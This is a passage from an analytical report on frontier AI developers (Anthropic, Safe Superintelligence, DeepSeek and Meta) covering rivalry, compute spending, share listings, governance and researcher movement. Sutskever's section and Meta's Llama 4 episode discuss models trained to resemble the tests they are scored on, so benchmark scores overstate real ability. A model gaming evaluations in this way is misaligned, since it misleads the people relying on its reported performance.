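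The two companies have kept reacting to each other. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the benchmarking company Arena, told Reuters that the rivalry was "all-out war" and that when one company released a new model, the other usually followed soon after. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The shared release date shows competition for attention more clearly than competition over research speed, because a company can hold a finished model and choose when to announce it. Competition for attention can still affect safety if executives shorten final testing to announce before a rival.

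*Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) traces a "race-like dynamic" towards more powerful models to the schism between OpenAI and Anthropic. Showing this would require evidence that the pace of capability improvements changed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase.

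The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's scores on a composite index of capabilities began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change then, but it rose similarly in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic was late to large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning and got the same one-time speedup that OpenAI had already had, so the frontier as a whole did not double its speed twice.

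If nostalgebraist is right, much of Anthropic's recent acceleration was catching up. But its scores were rising slightly faster than OpenAI's before either change and after both, so Anthropic has now taken the lead. This supports the objection, because the leading company is moving faster than its nearest rival. However, nobody can observe a world in which Anthropic's founders stayed at OpenAI, where they had already helped build GPT-3 and might have sped up OpenAI's progress instead.

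### An early bet on code

Anthropic has had a Claude app since 2023, but it concentrated on selling models to businesses while OpenAI added a video app, a browser and a shopping service. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became popular with programmers in 2024. In February 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Code, an agent that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs the resulting software. OpenAI and Google made such tools a priority only later, so Anthropic probably wasn't imitating them when it focused on code.

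Anthropic's revenue reached $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, up 1,300% from a year earlier, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. About 80% came from businesses that pay by usage. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead largely to its early focus on these customers. The investment site inter.capital puts Claude's share of businesses' AI coding work at 42% to 54%, against about 21% for OpenAI, but such a wide range suggests the underlying surveys measured different things.

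Anthropic's motive for focusing on coding is hard to isolate, because coding served both its research plan and its sales. The company also had less choice than the results suggest. ChatGPT had an enormous head start with consumers, and a small company without an advertising business could hardly afford to serve hundreds of millions of people for free. A company with no interest in AGI might also have chosen to focus on coding.

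Anthropic's prospectus describes a single pool of compute that research and customers share. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip, whether Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD designed it. Managers can then move capacity to whichever use they value most. Researchers can use chips that customers don't need, but when demand rises suddenly, someone has to decide whether an experiment should wait.

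By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. If these categories cover all of its compute, research and development took about four fifths. The share used to make models more capable must be somewhat lower, because Anthropic also uses compute for safety research.

Customers were meanwhile asking for more than Anthropic could supply. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that new usage limits had frustrated many of them. A company that cared mainly about this year's income would have moved more chips from research to customers. But investors may want the next model more than this year's income, so the way Anthropic divided its chips shows that it was willing to wait for a later goal, but not what that goal was.

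A dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for a principle. Early in 2026 the company refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to the news digest particlenews.pages.dev, officials labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon ended its contracts, and by June the company was contesting that decision in court. But the dispute was about limits on how people use Anthropic's models, and the company has not made a comparable sacrifice over how fast it develops them.

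### Chips rented from a rival

A shortage of compute led Anthropic to rent a data centre from SpaceX, which owns xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $45 billion over three years, to use Colossus 1, a Memphis site full of Nvidia chips. CNBC found the terms in SpaceX's prospectus, according to youraireference.pages.dev (2026). Further deals up to October raised the possible total to $120.5 billion, by Forlini's account.

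The obvious attraction was speed, since Colossus 1 already existed and new data centres take years to build and connect to power. Anthropic was also used to depending on competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply most of its compute, own part of the company, buy its models and build their own. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its plans from what it orders. A fourth supplier gives Anthropic an alternative if one of them puts its own needs first.

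The first SpaceX contract is also unusually flexible, because either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could leave if demand fell, whereas it must pay for much of its other capacity whether it uses the chips or not. But SpaceX could take the data centre back just as quickly, perhaps when xAI had a promising model to train. Anthropic has begun leasing its own data centres through its Anthropic Direct programme, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years, partly to reduce such dependence.

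The contract suggests that not every developer puts winning the race to AGI first. If Elon Musk believed that the next few years of training would decide the outcome, he would have good reason to keep the chips for xAI. But SpaceX was preparing to list its shares, which it did in June, and $15 billion a year from a reliable tenant would have appealed to investors. Anthropic justifies competing by pointing to its rivals' lower standards, yet SpaceX can spend Anthropic's payments on xAI's next models.

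### Better algorithms and less compute than outsiders assumed

Anthropic seems to need these chips less for its final training runs than outsiders had thought. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms.

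Anthropic clarified that the figure includes RL and other training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment there that "most" does not rule out that the largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, used more.

A training run of 10^26 operations is small for a company of Anthropic's size. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run would take roughly 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Ten such runs would cost about a seventh of what Anthropic spent on research compute in six months. Much of the rest presumably goes to experiments, failed attempts and the largest models. If so, Anthropic uses its chips mainly to find out how to train a model, and the final run costs comparatively little.

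Kaplan's figures also show RL improving Claude while pretraining loss barely changed. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. These scores came from different evaluation settings, so small differences between them mean little.

This is consistent with Pachocki's view that good algorithms tend to come where compute is plentiful, since Anthropic spends so much on compute for research. McCandlish says compute remains an important foundation for research. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

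If algorithms matter this much, the objection to Anthropic's strategy is stronger. Chips are scarce, so when Anthropic buys them, other developers have fewer, and the overall pace of AI development may change little. But many developers can use the same idea. Another excellent research team can find improvements sooner than others would have, and departing employees can carry them to competitors even when the company publishes nothing. Anthropic's secrecy about its methods is therefore consistent with its stated wish to avoid accelerating others. It also protects a commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given secret serves.

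McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the compute figures would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, since developers usually keep such figures confidential. But Kaplan published them two weeks after the company listed its shares, and a claim to train frontier models cheaply is also attractive to investors.

### The race to list shares

OpenAI and Anthropic competed over share listings as well as chatbots. Reuters reported that many advisers expected OpenAI to begin the process first, and OpenAI had told some investors it was aiming for September. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. OpenAI announced its filing a week later.

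Listing first had a practical advantage. Gil Luria, an analyst at D. A. Davidson, told Reuters that the first company to list would set the pattern for how frontier developers report their finances. Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. Anthropic includes everything that customers pay, even the part it later passes to Amazon and Google, while OpenAI subtracts Microsoft's share. OpenAI told investors that Anthropic's method overstated revenue by billions of dollars, and Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting practice. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, also mentioned speculation that an early Anthropic listing could reduce demand for shares in OpenAI, which was less profitable.

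Anthropic went public before OpenAI. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that it had closed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. A private placement raised another $26 billion, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). The Associated Press called the initial public offering the biggest ever. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected OpenAI to follow in 2027.

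Anthropic had little immediate need for the cash. It still held most of the money it had raised from earlier investors, and Mowshowitz calculated that in the first half of the year its operations had brought in more cash than they used. Its compute commitments gave it a sound financial reason to raise more but don't explain why it hurried, which was probably because of competition with OpenAI.

### What public shareholders change

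New shareholders have almost no power to change Anthropic's direction by voting. The seven co-founders control a company that holds one special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Public shareholders get one vote per share, and the business partners who hold another class of shares generally get none.

Neither group elects most of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and have expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic created the trust to help the company balance profit against its public purpose. On paper, the trustees could install a board willing to slow down.

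In practice the founders have more power than the Trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which would gain real control only after enough founders had left. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The trustees could still make a reckless decision embarrassing by publicly replacing directors, but they are a weak check on founders who have the employees' support.

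Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors more freedom than duties. Delaware law treats a director as having properly balanced profit against the company's other obligations if the decision was informed, disinterested and within the bounds of sound judgment. The directors could therefore defend either a costly delay for safety or a decision to release the model on time. Only stockholders, not people the company harms, can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many investment funds now meet that condition, and they are more likely to complain about lost profits than about too little caution.

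Most of the pressure will therefore come through the share price. A low price makes raising money more expensive and reduces the value of the stock Anthropic pays its researchers. Forrester expects public investors to demand predictable growth and profit, which frontier research does not provide very reliably. According to Fortune, the shares fell below the offer price within a week of the listing but were about 45% above it by 4 December.

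Anthropic's suppliers may restrict it more than its shareholders do. It has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, by Kahn's count, while in June its customers had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Many customers can reduce their usage or leave with little notice. Anthropic told investors that to meet these commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". If it slowed down alone and customers moved to a better model from OpenAI or Google, it would still have to pay for much of the compute. If every developer had to slow down, customers would not have that better model to move to, but Anthropic would still owe the money.

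## Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek: pursuing AGI with few products

Anthropic has to keep selling because it has promised to pay for so much compute. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and DeepSeek tried to avoid this. SSI has never sold anything. DeepSeek charges developers to use its models on its servers, but it also gives the models away for anyone to run. If the goal of building AGI could by itself determine what a company does, its influence should be easiest to see in these two.

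### One goal and one product

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, about a month after he left OpenAI. His partners were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Fortune, 2024). SSI's founding statement calls it a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning that it would build superintelligence directly, without selling weaker systems on the way. The founders promised that their business model would keep safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

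SSI plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Its statement includes no way to tell whether safety is ahead and no plan for what the company would do if safety fell behind.

Investors backed SSI's plan with $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, then $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). Its valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months, although it had released nothing to the public. A copy of the company's Wikipedia article, *Safe Superintelligence Inc*, lists about 20 employees in March 2025 and 50 that July. SSI still had roughly 50 in November 2026.

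Meta, which was recruiting researchers from many of its rivals, offered to buy SSI in 2025. Sutskever told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that November, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that he had refused the offer but that Gross, then SSI's chief executive, "in some sense said yes." Gross left for Meta, where he could turn his stake into cash much sooner. Sutskever became chief executive and Levy president.

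Patel asked Sutskever whether a co-founder would leave if SSI were making breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that Gross was the only person from SSI to join Meta. That is some evidence of confidence among the staff, who presumably could have found well-paid work elsewhere. But the reply explains why Meta's money was attractive without showing that the research was going well, and Gross knew more about that research than any outsider. His departure does show that a company with no products can lose people to competitors. A buyer would be paying almost entirely for SSI's staff and their ideas ($32 billion divided among 50 employees is $640 million each), so SSI may be more exposed than most companies.

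### Sutskever's return to research

Sutskever told Patel that the years from about 2012 to 2020 were an age of research and that those from 2020 to 2025 were an age of scaling. Companies loved scaling, he said, because it was a low-risk investment. If they put more data and compute into a known recipe, they could expect a better model, whereas nobody can promise that a researcher will have a good idea. But everyone did the same thing, and the field ended up with "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he thinks a second age of research has begun, this time with big computers.

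He most wants to solve the problem of generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to unfamiliar situations. He compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He suspects that developers make the problem worse by designing reinforcement learning (RL) tasks to resemble the tests they will later report scores on. The models then look better on tests than they are at ordinary work.

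People also learn from far fewer examples than models do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, partly because they can sense at once how badly they are doing. The equivalent in RL is a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. In the simplest form of RL, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. With a good value function, it could recognise after a thousand steps that an approach was hopeless and immediately learn to avoid it. Sutskever expects value functions to speed up learning but thinks a model could learn the same things without them. He believes some deeper principle explains why people learn so well, but he wouldn't describe it because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

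Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from much of the same history. He regards new algorithms largely as discoveries that researchers make while scaling. Both men want to build AGI or something beyond it, but their research programmes differ because they disagree about where ideas come from.

Events since the interview have gone against Sutskever's prediction that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in 2026, and its models made large advances in mathematics. His complaint about tests has held up better. Naam also found that models manage much shorter tasks in OpenAI's own research than their benchmark scores imply. Sutskever thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, so it is too early to say whether he was right about what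 such a system requires.

### Can a small lab test big ideas?

SSI's plan depends on good ideas being fairly cheap to test. Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet, the image recognition network he helped create in 2012, used two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. He also argued that SSI's $3 billion, its total funding at the time, went further than it seemed because rivals spend much of their money on serving customers, sales staff and product features, and divide the rest among many lines of research.

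Patel was not convinced. He cited estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, and asked how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer. It's a good question, because AlexNet and the transformer are examples chosen with hindsight. Many ideas that work on a few chips disappoint on thousands, and researchers find out which ones hold up by testing them at larger scales. The spending gap has also widened. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent more on compute and infrastructure for research and development than SSI has raised since its founding.

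Sutskever's argument is more convincing if it applies only to showing that an idea works. He granted that much more compute helps anyone trying to build the best system. SSI would therefore eventually need a lot of it, and it began buying more the following summer.

### The straight shot becomes a "maybe"

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot to superintelligence, Sutskever answered "maybe". He still saw much merit in avoiding the "rat race" of the market, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But the work might take too long, and he had come to think that people need to see powerful AI to prepare for it. He said that even those who build it find it hard to imagine what future systems will be like.

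Patel also argued that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became reliable mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and he saw no reason why superintelligence would be different. Sutskever replied that any plan, including a straight shot, would involve gradual release.

Sutskever's idea of superintelligence gives SSI another reason to release something. He describes a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and compares it to a "superintelligent 15-year-old" eager to start work as a programmer or a doctor. Such a system would finish learning on the job, so SSI would have to place it with software companies and hospitals, which would want contracts, support and some assurance that it was safe. That is very close to having a product and customers, so if Sutskever's research succeeds, it will probably lead SSI back to the market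 it was designed to avoid. When asked how the company would make money, he said only that the answer "will reveal itself".

### SSI's deal with Nvidia

On 27 July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had made a "substantial investment" in SSI and would give the company access to Vera Rubin, its next generation of AI hardware. Reuters and Bloomberg put the investment at roughly $5 billion, according to it-daily's *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* (2026). SSI expected to have ten times as much compute within twelve months. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said. This is consistent with what he told Patel, since he had never denied that a proven idea needs big computers.

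Nvidia made the deal after SSI gave it "rare access" to its research, and it is the only outsider known to have reviewed the work. Its approval is some evidence that the research is promising, but Nvidia gains whenever a developer scales up. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that SSI would probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. If so, Nvidia is risking much less than $5 billion on Sutskever's ideas.

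The deal also makes SSI more dependent on companies that own or supply its competitors. SSI had used Google's chips since April 2025, and Google's parent, Alphabet, owns Google DeepMind and holds shares in SSI. Nvidia sells hardware to nearly every developer SSI hopes to overtake, and it has now seen research that SSI won't show to anyone else.

Gavin Baker, whose investment fund Atreides owns part of SSI, predicted that the company would launch a model in August. Globes repeated the prediction and described a model that could permanently update itself while reading a document. No model had appeared by 25 November. The description closely resembles the continual learning that Sutskever had discussed with Patel, so the experts Globes consulted may have been guessing from that interview. Globes also wrote that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for signs of progress towards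 a product. It named no source for this, and the article's main prediction was wrong. Still, investors had reason to ask after waiting two years, and one of them had publicly predicted when a model would launch.

FutureSearch estimates a 3% chance that SSI will release or announce anything before 2027 and a 40% chance that it will show the public nothing through 2028. The forecast relies partly on Sutskever's softer position on releases, which FutureSearch dates to July 2026. But he had already taken that position eight months earlier, and SSI still stayed silent.

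SSI has published no model, paper or safety test, so outsiders cannot check its central promise of safety. SiliconANGLE wrote in *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) that the company's focus on safety sets it apart from peers that have lowered their standards. That may well be true, but the only evidence for SSI's standards is what the company says about them.

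### DeepSeek, a lab paid for by a hedge fund

Liang Wenfeng made his fortune with High-Flyer, a fund that uses computer models to trade shares, and started DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money. That year he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that he was aiming for AGI and would concentrate on models, leaving most applications to others. He thought venture investors would want returns too soon. High-Flyer already had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, bought before the United States restricted their sale to China. In a second interview in 2024, Liang said DeepSeek's problem was the ban on exporting advanced chips and had never been money.

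He also described an unusually loose organisation. DeepSeek hired mainly recent graduates and people with a few years' experience. They chose their own problems, recruited interested colleagues, and could run experiments on the company's chips without asking permission. Managers assigned more people and hardware once an idea looked promising. One young researcher's interest in how models store the text they have processed led to multi-head latent attention, a technique that greatly reduces the memory a model needs while it generates an answer. DeepSeek built a team around the idea and used it in its V2 model of 2024.

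The technique was valuable because DeepSeek was short of chips. The design of its next model, V3, was valuable for the same reason. V3 has 671 billion weights (the numbers that training sets) but uses only 37 billion of them for any one fragment of text. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, which excludes earlier experiments. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, and published the model's weights and an account of how it had used RL. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected.

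The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on chips from the Chinese firm Huawei, with official encouragement, but had gone back to Nvidia's after persistent failures. In the technical report for V3.2, released that December, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute, and proposed more pretraining as the remedy. DeepSeek had found ways to reduce the cost of each model, but its researchers did not regard them as a substitute for scale.

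### Outside investors arrive

By 2026 Liang needed money as well as chips. In June DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, worth about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang personally contributed some 20 billion yuan, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The largest outside backers were the technology group Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). Liang told the investors that DeepSeek wanted to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and had no interest in anything else.

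Liang warned investors that he wasn't interested in business other than AGI, and he supplied two fifths of the money himself, which helped him keep control. A founder who cared only about returns would have had little reason to do either. These actions are better evidence of commitment to AGI than a mission statement, because he had to give something up to take them.

Raising money from outside investors caused trouble almost immediately. While High-Flyer paid for everything, Liang had not needed to explain DeepSeek's weaknesses to outsiders. In July someone leaked remarks he had made to prospective backers about China's dependence on Nvidia and its lag behind the United States, and they spread on Chinese social media. Liang then suspended a second round that would have valued the company at about $71 billion before the new investment, according to *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's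 leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The suspension was brief. In October DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion from Chinese technology investors and some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. State-backed shareholders may want things that Liang doesn't. For example, China would like its developers to use Chinese chips, and DeepSeek had already lost time trying to use them.

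### What the two gain by selling little

| | Safe Superintelligence | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Venture investors, Alphabet and Nvidia | High-Flyer at first; since June 2026 also Liang himself, Chinese companies and state-backed institutions |
| Who sets the research agenda | Sutskever, around a few ideas of his own | Liang sets the aim; by his 2024 account, researchers propose the projects |
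| What it publishes | No models or papers | Model weights and technical reports |
| Outside feedback | Nvidia's private review | Users, independent testers and developers who adapt the models |

DeepSeek's openness helps it discover its mistakes, because anyone can run its models, compare them with others and report what they do badly. SSI has to rely on its own judgement, and Sutskever has explained why that is risky. If researchers at other companies fool themselves by training models for the tests they care about, a small group that invents its own tests and shows nobody the results could do the same and take longer to notice.

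Giving models away also costs DeepSeek income, since other companies can host them and keep the revenue. Publishing its methods may speed up rivals, which can use them at once. Liang had already explained the policy to 36Kr, saying that keeping models closed would give only a temporary advantage and that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work. The policy fits a company that puts research ahead of revenue, but it also makes sense for one that trails the leaders and needs users and recruits. Some staff still left, including Luo Fuli, who had worked on V2 and went to Xiaomi to lead its work on language models.

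Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek escaped the kind of competition that led OpenAI to declare a code red. As far as anyone can tell, neither has had to drop a research project because a rival's chatbot was gaining users. They still competed for staff and chips, and when they needed more compute, they had to persuade investors that they could catch up with much larger companies.

Unlike Anthropic, SSI could pause training for six months to work on safety without losing customers. But it has never said what would make it pause, and if it has ever paused, nobody outside the company would know.

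## Meta's superintelligence unit and the competition for researchers

In the spring of 2025, Meta had plenty of money from advertising but no model that could compete with the leaders'. Zuckerberg set out to hire people who had already built such models elsewhere. Meta also tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, but hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross, instead.

### From Llama 4 to a new unit

Meta had given away the weights of its Llama models since 2023, and many programmers had built on them. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed them, especially at coding. Meta had advertised a high place on Arena's leaderboard, where people choose between two anonymous answers, but it had earned that place with a version tuned for conversation that nobody could download, and the version it gave away ranked far lower. Meta then postponed Behemoth, the largest model in the series. Yann LeCun,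 Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved.

Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta was aiming for general intelligence, but he didn't rebuild its AI staff until June 2025. Since he already had the goal, it can't explain why he acted then, but the fact that Meta had fallen behind its competitors can.

That month Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for other developers. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to run its AI work, and Meta has been on a hiring spree ever since, according to Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. Wang had sold data to frontier developers but had never led the training of a frontier model. After the deal, Google and OpenAI reportedly began cutting ties with Scale, presumably because they didn't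 want Meta to learn what data they were ordering. The deal thus damaged Scale's business, but Meta probably cared more about hiring Wang and his colleagues.

Meta announced the unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, at the end of June. In July it named Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, as the unit's chief scientist. In August it divided the unit into four groups. TBD Lab, a small team under Wang, trains the largest models. FAIR, the research group that LeCun had founded in 2013, kept its long-term projects. The other two groups handle products and infrastructure.

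In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR, products and infrastructure, but spared TBD Lab and kept hiring for it. Wang told employees that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. LeCun, who doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, announced the next month that he would leave to start his own company.

Meta's leaders may have cut FAIR because they had concluded that a few people with a great many chips would get further than a large and varied research staff. This explains the cuts better than a need to save money or a wish to punish FAIR for Llama 4, since Meta could easily have afforded the salaries and a different division had been mainly responsible for the model. OpenAI had made a similar choice after 2017, but Meta made it only after seeing the approach succeed elsewhere.

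### What Meta offered

Meta doesn't publish what it pays individual researchers, so the public figures come from rivals, unnamed sources and people with an interest in disputing them. The most famous figure came from Altman, who said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, with even more in annual pay, and that none of his best people had accepted. He was trying to keep those employees at the time. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Meta's staff that offers of that size were for a few senior roles and weren't simple signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved to Meta from OpenAI's Zurich office, denied that they had received $100 million to sign.

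Newspapers reported larger packages for some individuals. According to The New York Times, the 24-year-old researcher Matt Deitke accepted about $250 million over four years after turning down half as much. The Wall Street Journal reported the record offer, to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, which could have reached $1.5 billion over six years under favourable conditions. Meta disputed that description. InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026) recounts that Tulloch turned the offer down and later joined Meta on terms that neither side disclosed.

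The reports support the conclusion that Meta offered a handful of people packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but not that $100 million was a normal price for an OpenAI researcher.

Even the largest offer was small compared with Meta's spending on hardware and buildings. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) describes a three-year plan to spend more than $600 billion on AI in the United States, or about $200 billion a year. A package of $1.5 billion over six years costs $250 million a year, about 0.125% of that. If one person's work made the whole investment 1% more productive, the gain would be worth about $2 billion a year, eight times the pay. But nobody knows in advance which researcher will produce such a gain, or whether they will stay long enough to do it.

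### Departures and new models

At least two researchers who left OpenAI for Meta in the summer of 2025 returned within weeks. Andrew Tulloch joined Meta that October and left the following September. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse assistant and a new family of models. He went to Anthropic to make its training and models more efficient.

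By then Meta had recovered much of the lost ground. In July 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced major gains in coding and computer use. In August the head of Artificial Analysis ranked Meta's models above Google's best models then on sale. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), published in October, introduced the company's most capable models so far and attributed them to a "ground-up overhaul" begun fourteen months earlier. Meta reported leading results on several tests of personal and professional agents.

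Meta also tested whether Muse Wonder Full, the stronger of the two new models, could do more than the tasks it had practised. It compared the model with an older one, Muse Spark 1.3, on tasks that its later training had targeted and others that it hadn't. For a given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better than Muse Spark 1.3 on the others. This test was sensible after Llama 4, and it addresses Sutskever's complaint that developers train their models for the tests, although Meta chose both sets of tasks.

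In November Meta released Muse Ember, a small, cheap model. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) reports that it matched the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost, although Meta estimated Muse Ember's costs itself. That month Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places on the Artificial Analysis index.

Meta had gone from an embarrassing release to just behind the leaders in about eighteen months. It is hard to say how much of this the new staff achieved, because Meta also gained a lot of new hardware at the same time. It trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, and it attributes the better results on unfamiliar tasks to "larger, stronger base models". But Zuckerberg had said that Meta was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so a lack of compute is a poor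 explanation for the earlier failure, and Meta probably needed people who knew how to use the hardware it already had.

### A small group changing employers

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025 with several former colleagues. By the summer of 2026 four of her co-founders had left. Tulloch left first, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026 after a dispute. Murati reportedly told her staff that she had dismissed Zoph for unethical conduct, while OpenAI's applications chief said that Zoph had told Murati he was thinking of leaving, and that OpenAI didn't share her concerns (Fortune, 2026).

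Lilian Weng was the fourth. She said being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement (RSI), according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

| Researcher | Recent employers, in order |
|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Meta, OpenAI, Thinking Machines, Meta, Anthropic |
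| Luke Metz | OpenAI, Thinking Machines, OpenAI, Meta |
| Barret Zoph | OpenAI, Thinking Machines, OpenAI (until June 2026) |
| Lilian Weng | OpenAI, Thinking Machines, OpenAI (reported) |
| Noam Shazeer | Google, Character.AI, Google, OpenAI |
| John Jumper | Google DeepMind, Anthropic |

Shazeer's case is the most expensive. He helped invent the transformer at Google, then left to found the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought him back. He stayed less than two years, leaving in June 2026 within a day of Jumper. Two more of AlphaFold's creators soon followed Jumper to Anthropic. A developer that loses one well-liked researcher can lose several, because people who leave to start companies bring friends with them, according to Tom Hurd, the founder of the data company Zeki, quoted in *Google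 DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

### What the retention data measure

Two firms have published figures on employee retention. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks more than 650 million professionals, released its report in May 2025. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) explains that SignalFire counted how many employees hired at least two years earlier were still at the company at the end of their second year. Zeki used public information from August 2026 on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers and executives.

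| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year retention (SignalFire, May 2025) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Hires per departure (Zeki) | 22 in 2025 | 5.7 in 2025 | about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 3 in 2025 |
| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) | 152% | 97% | 27% | Not reported |

SignalFire's retention figures cover only people who had joined by the spring of 2023, when Anthropic was a small company of early believers, and they were published just before Meta began its campaign. Meta's 64% also seems to cover the whole company, not just its AI staff. SignalFire (2026) left Meta out of its newer comparison of AI labs because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI staff separately.

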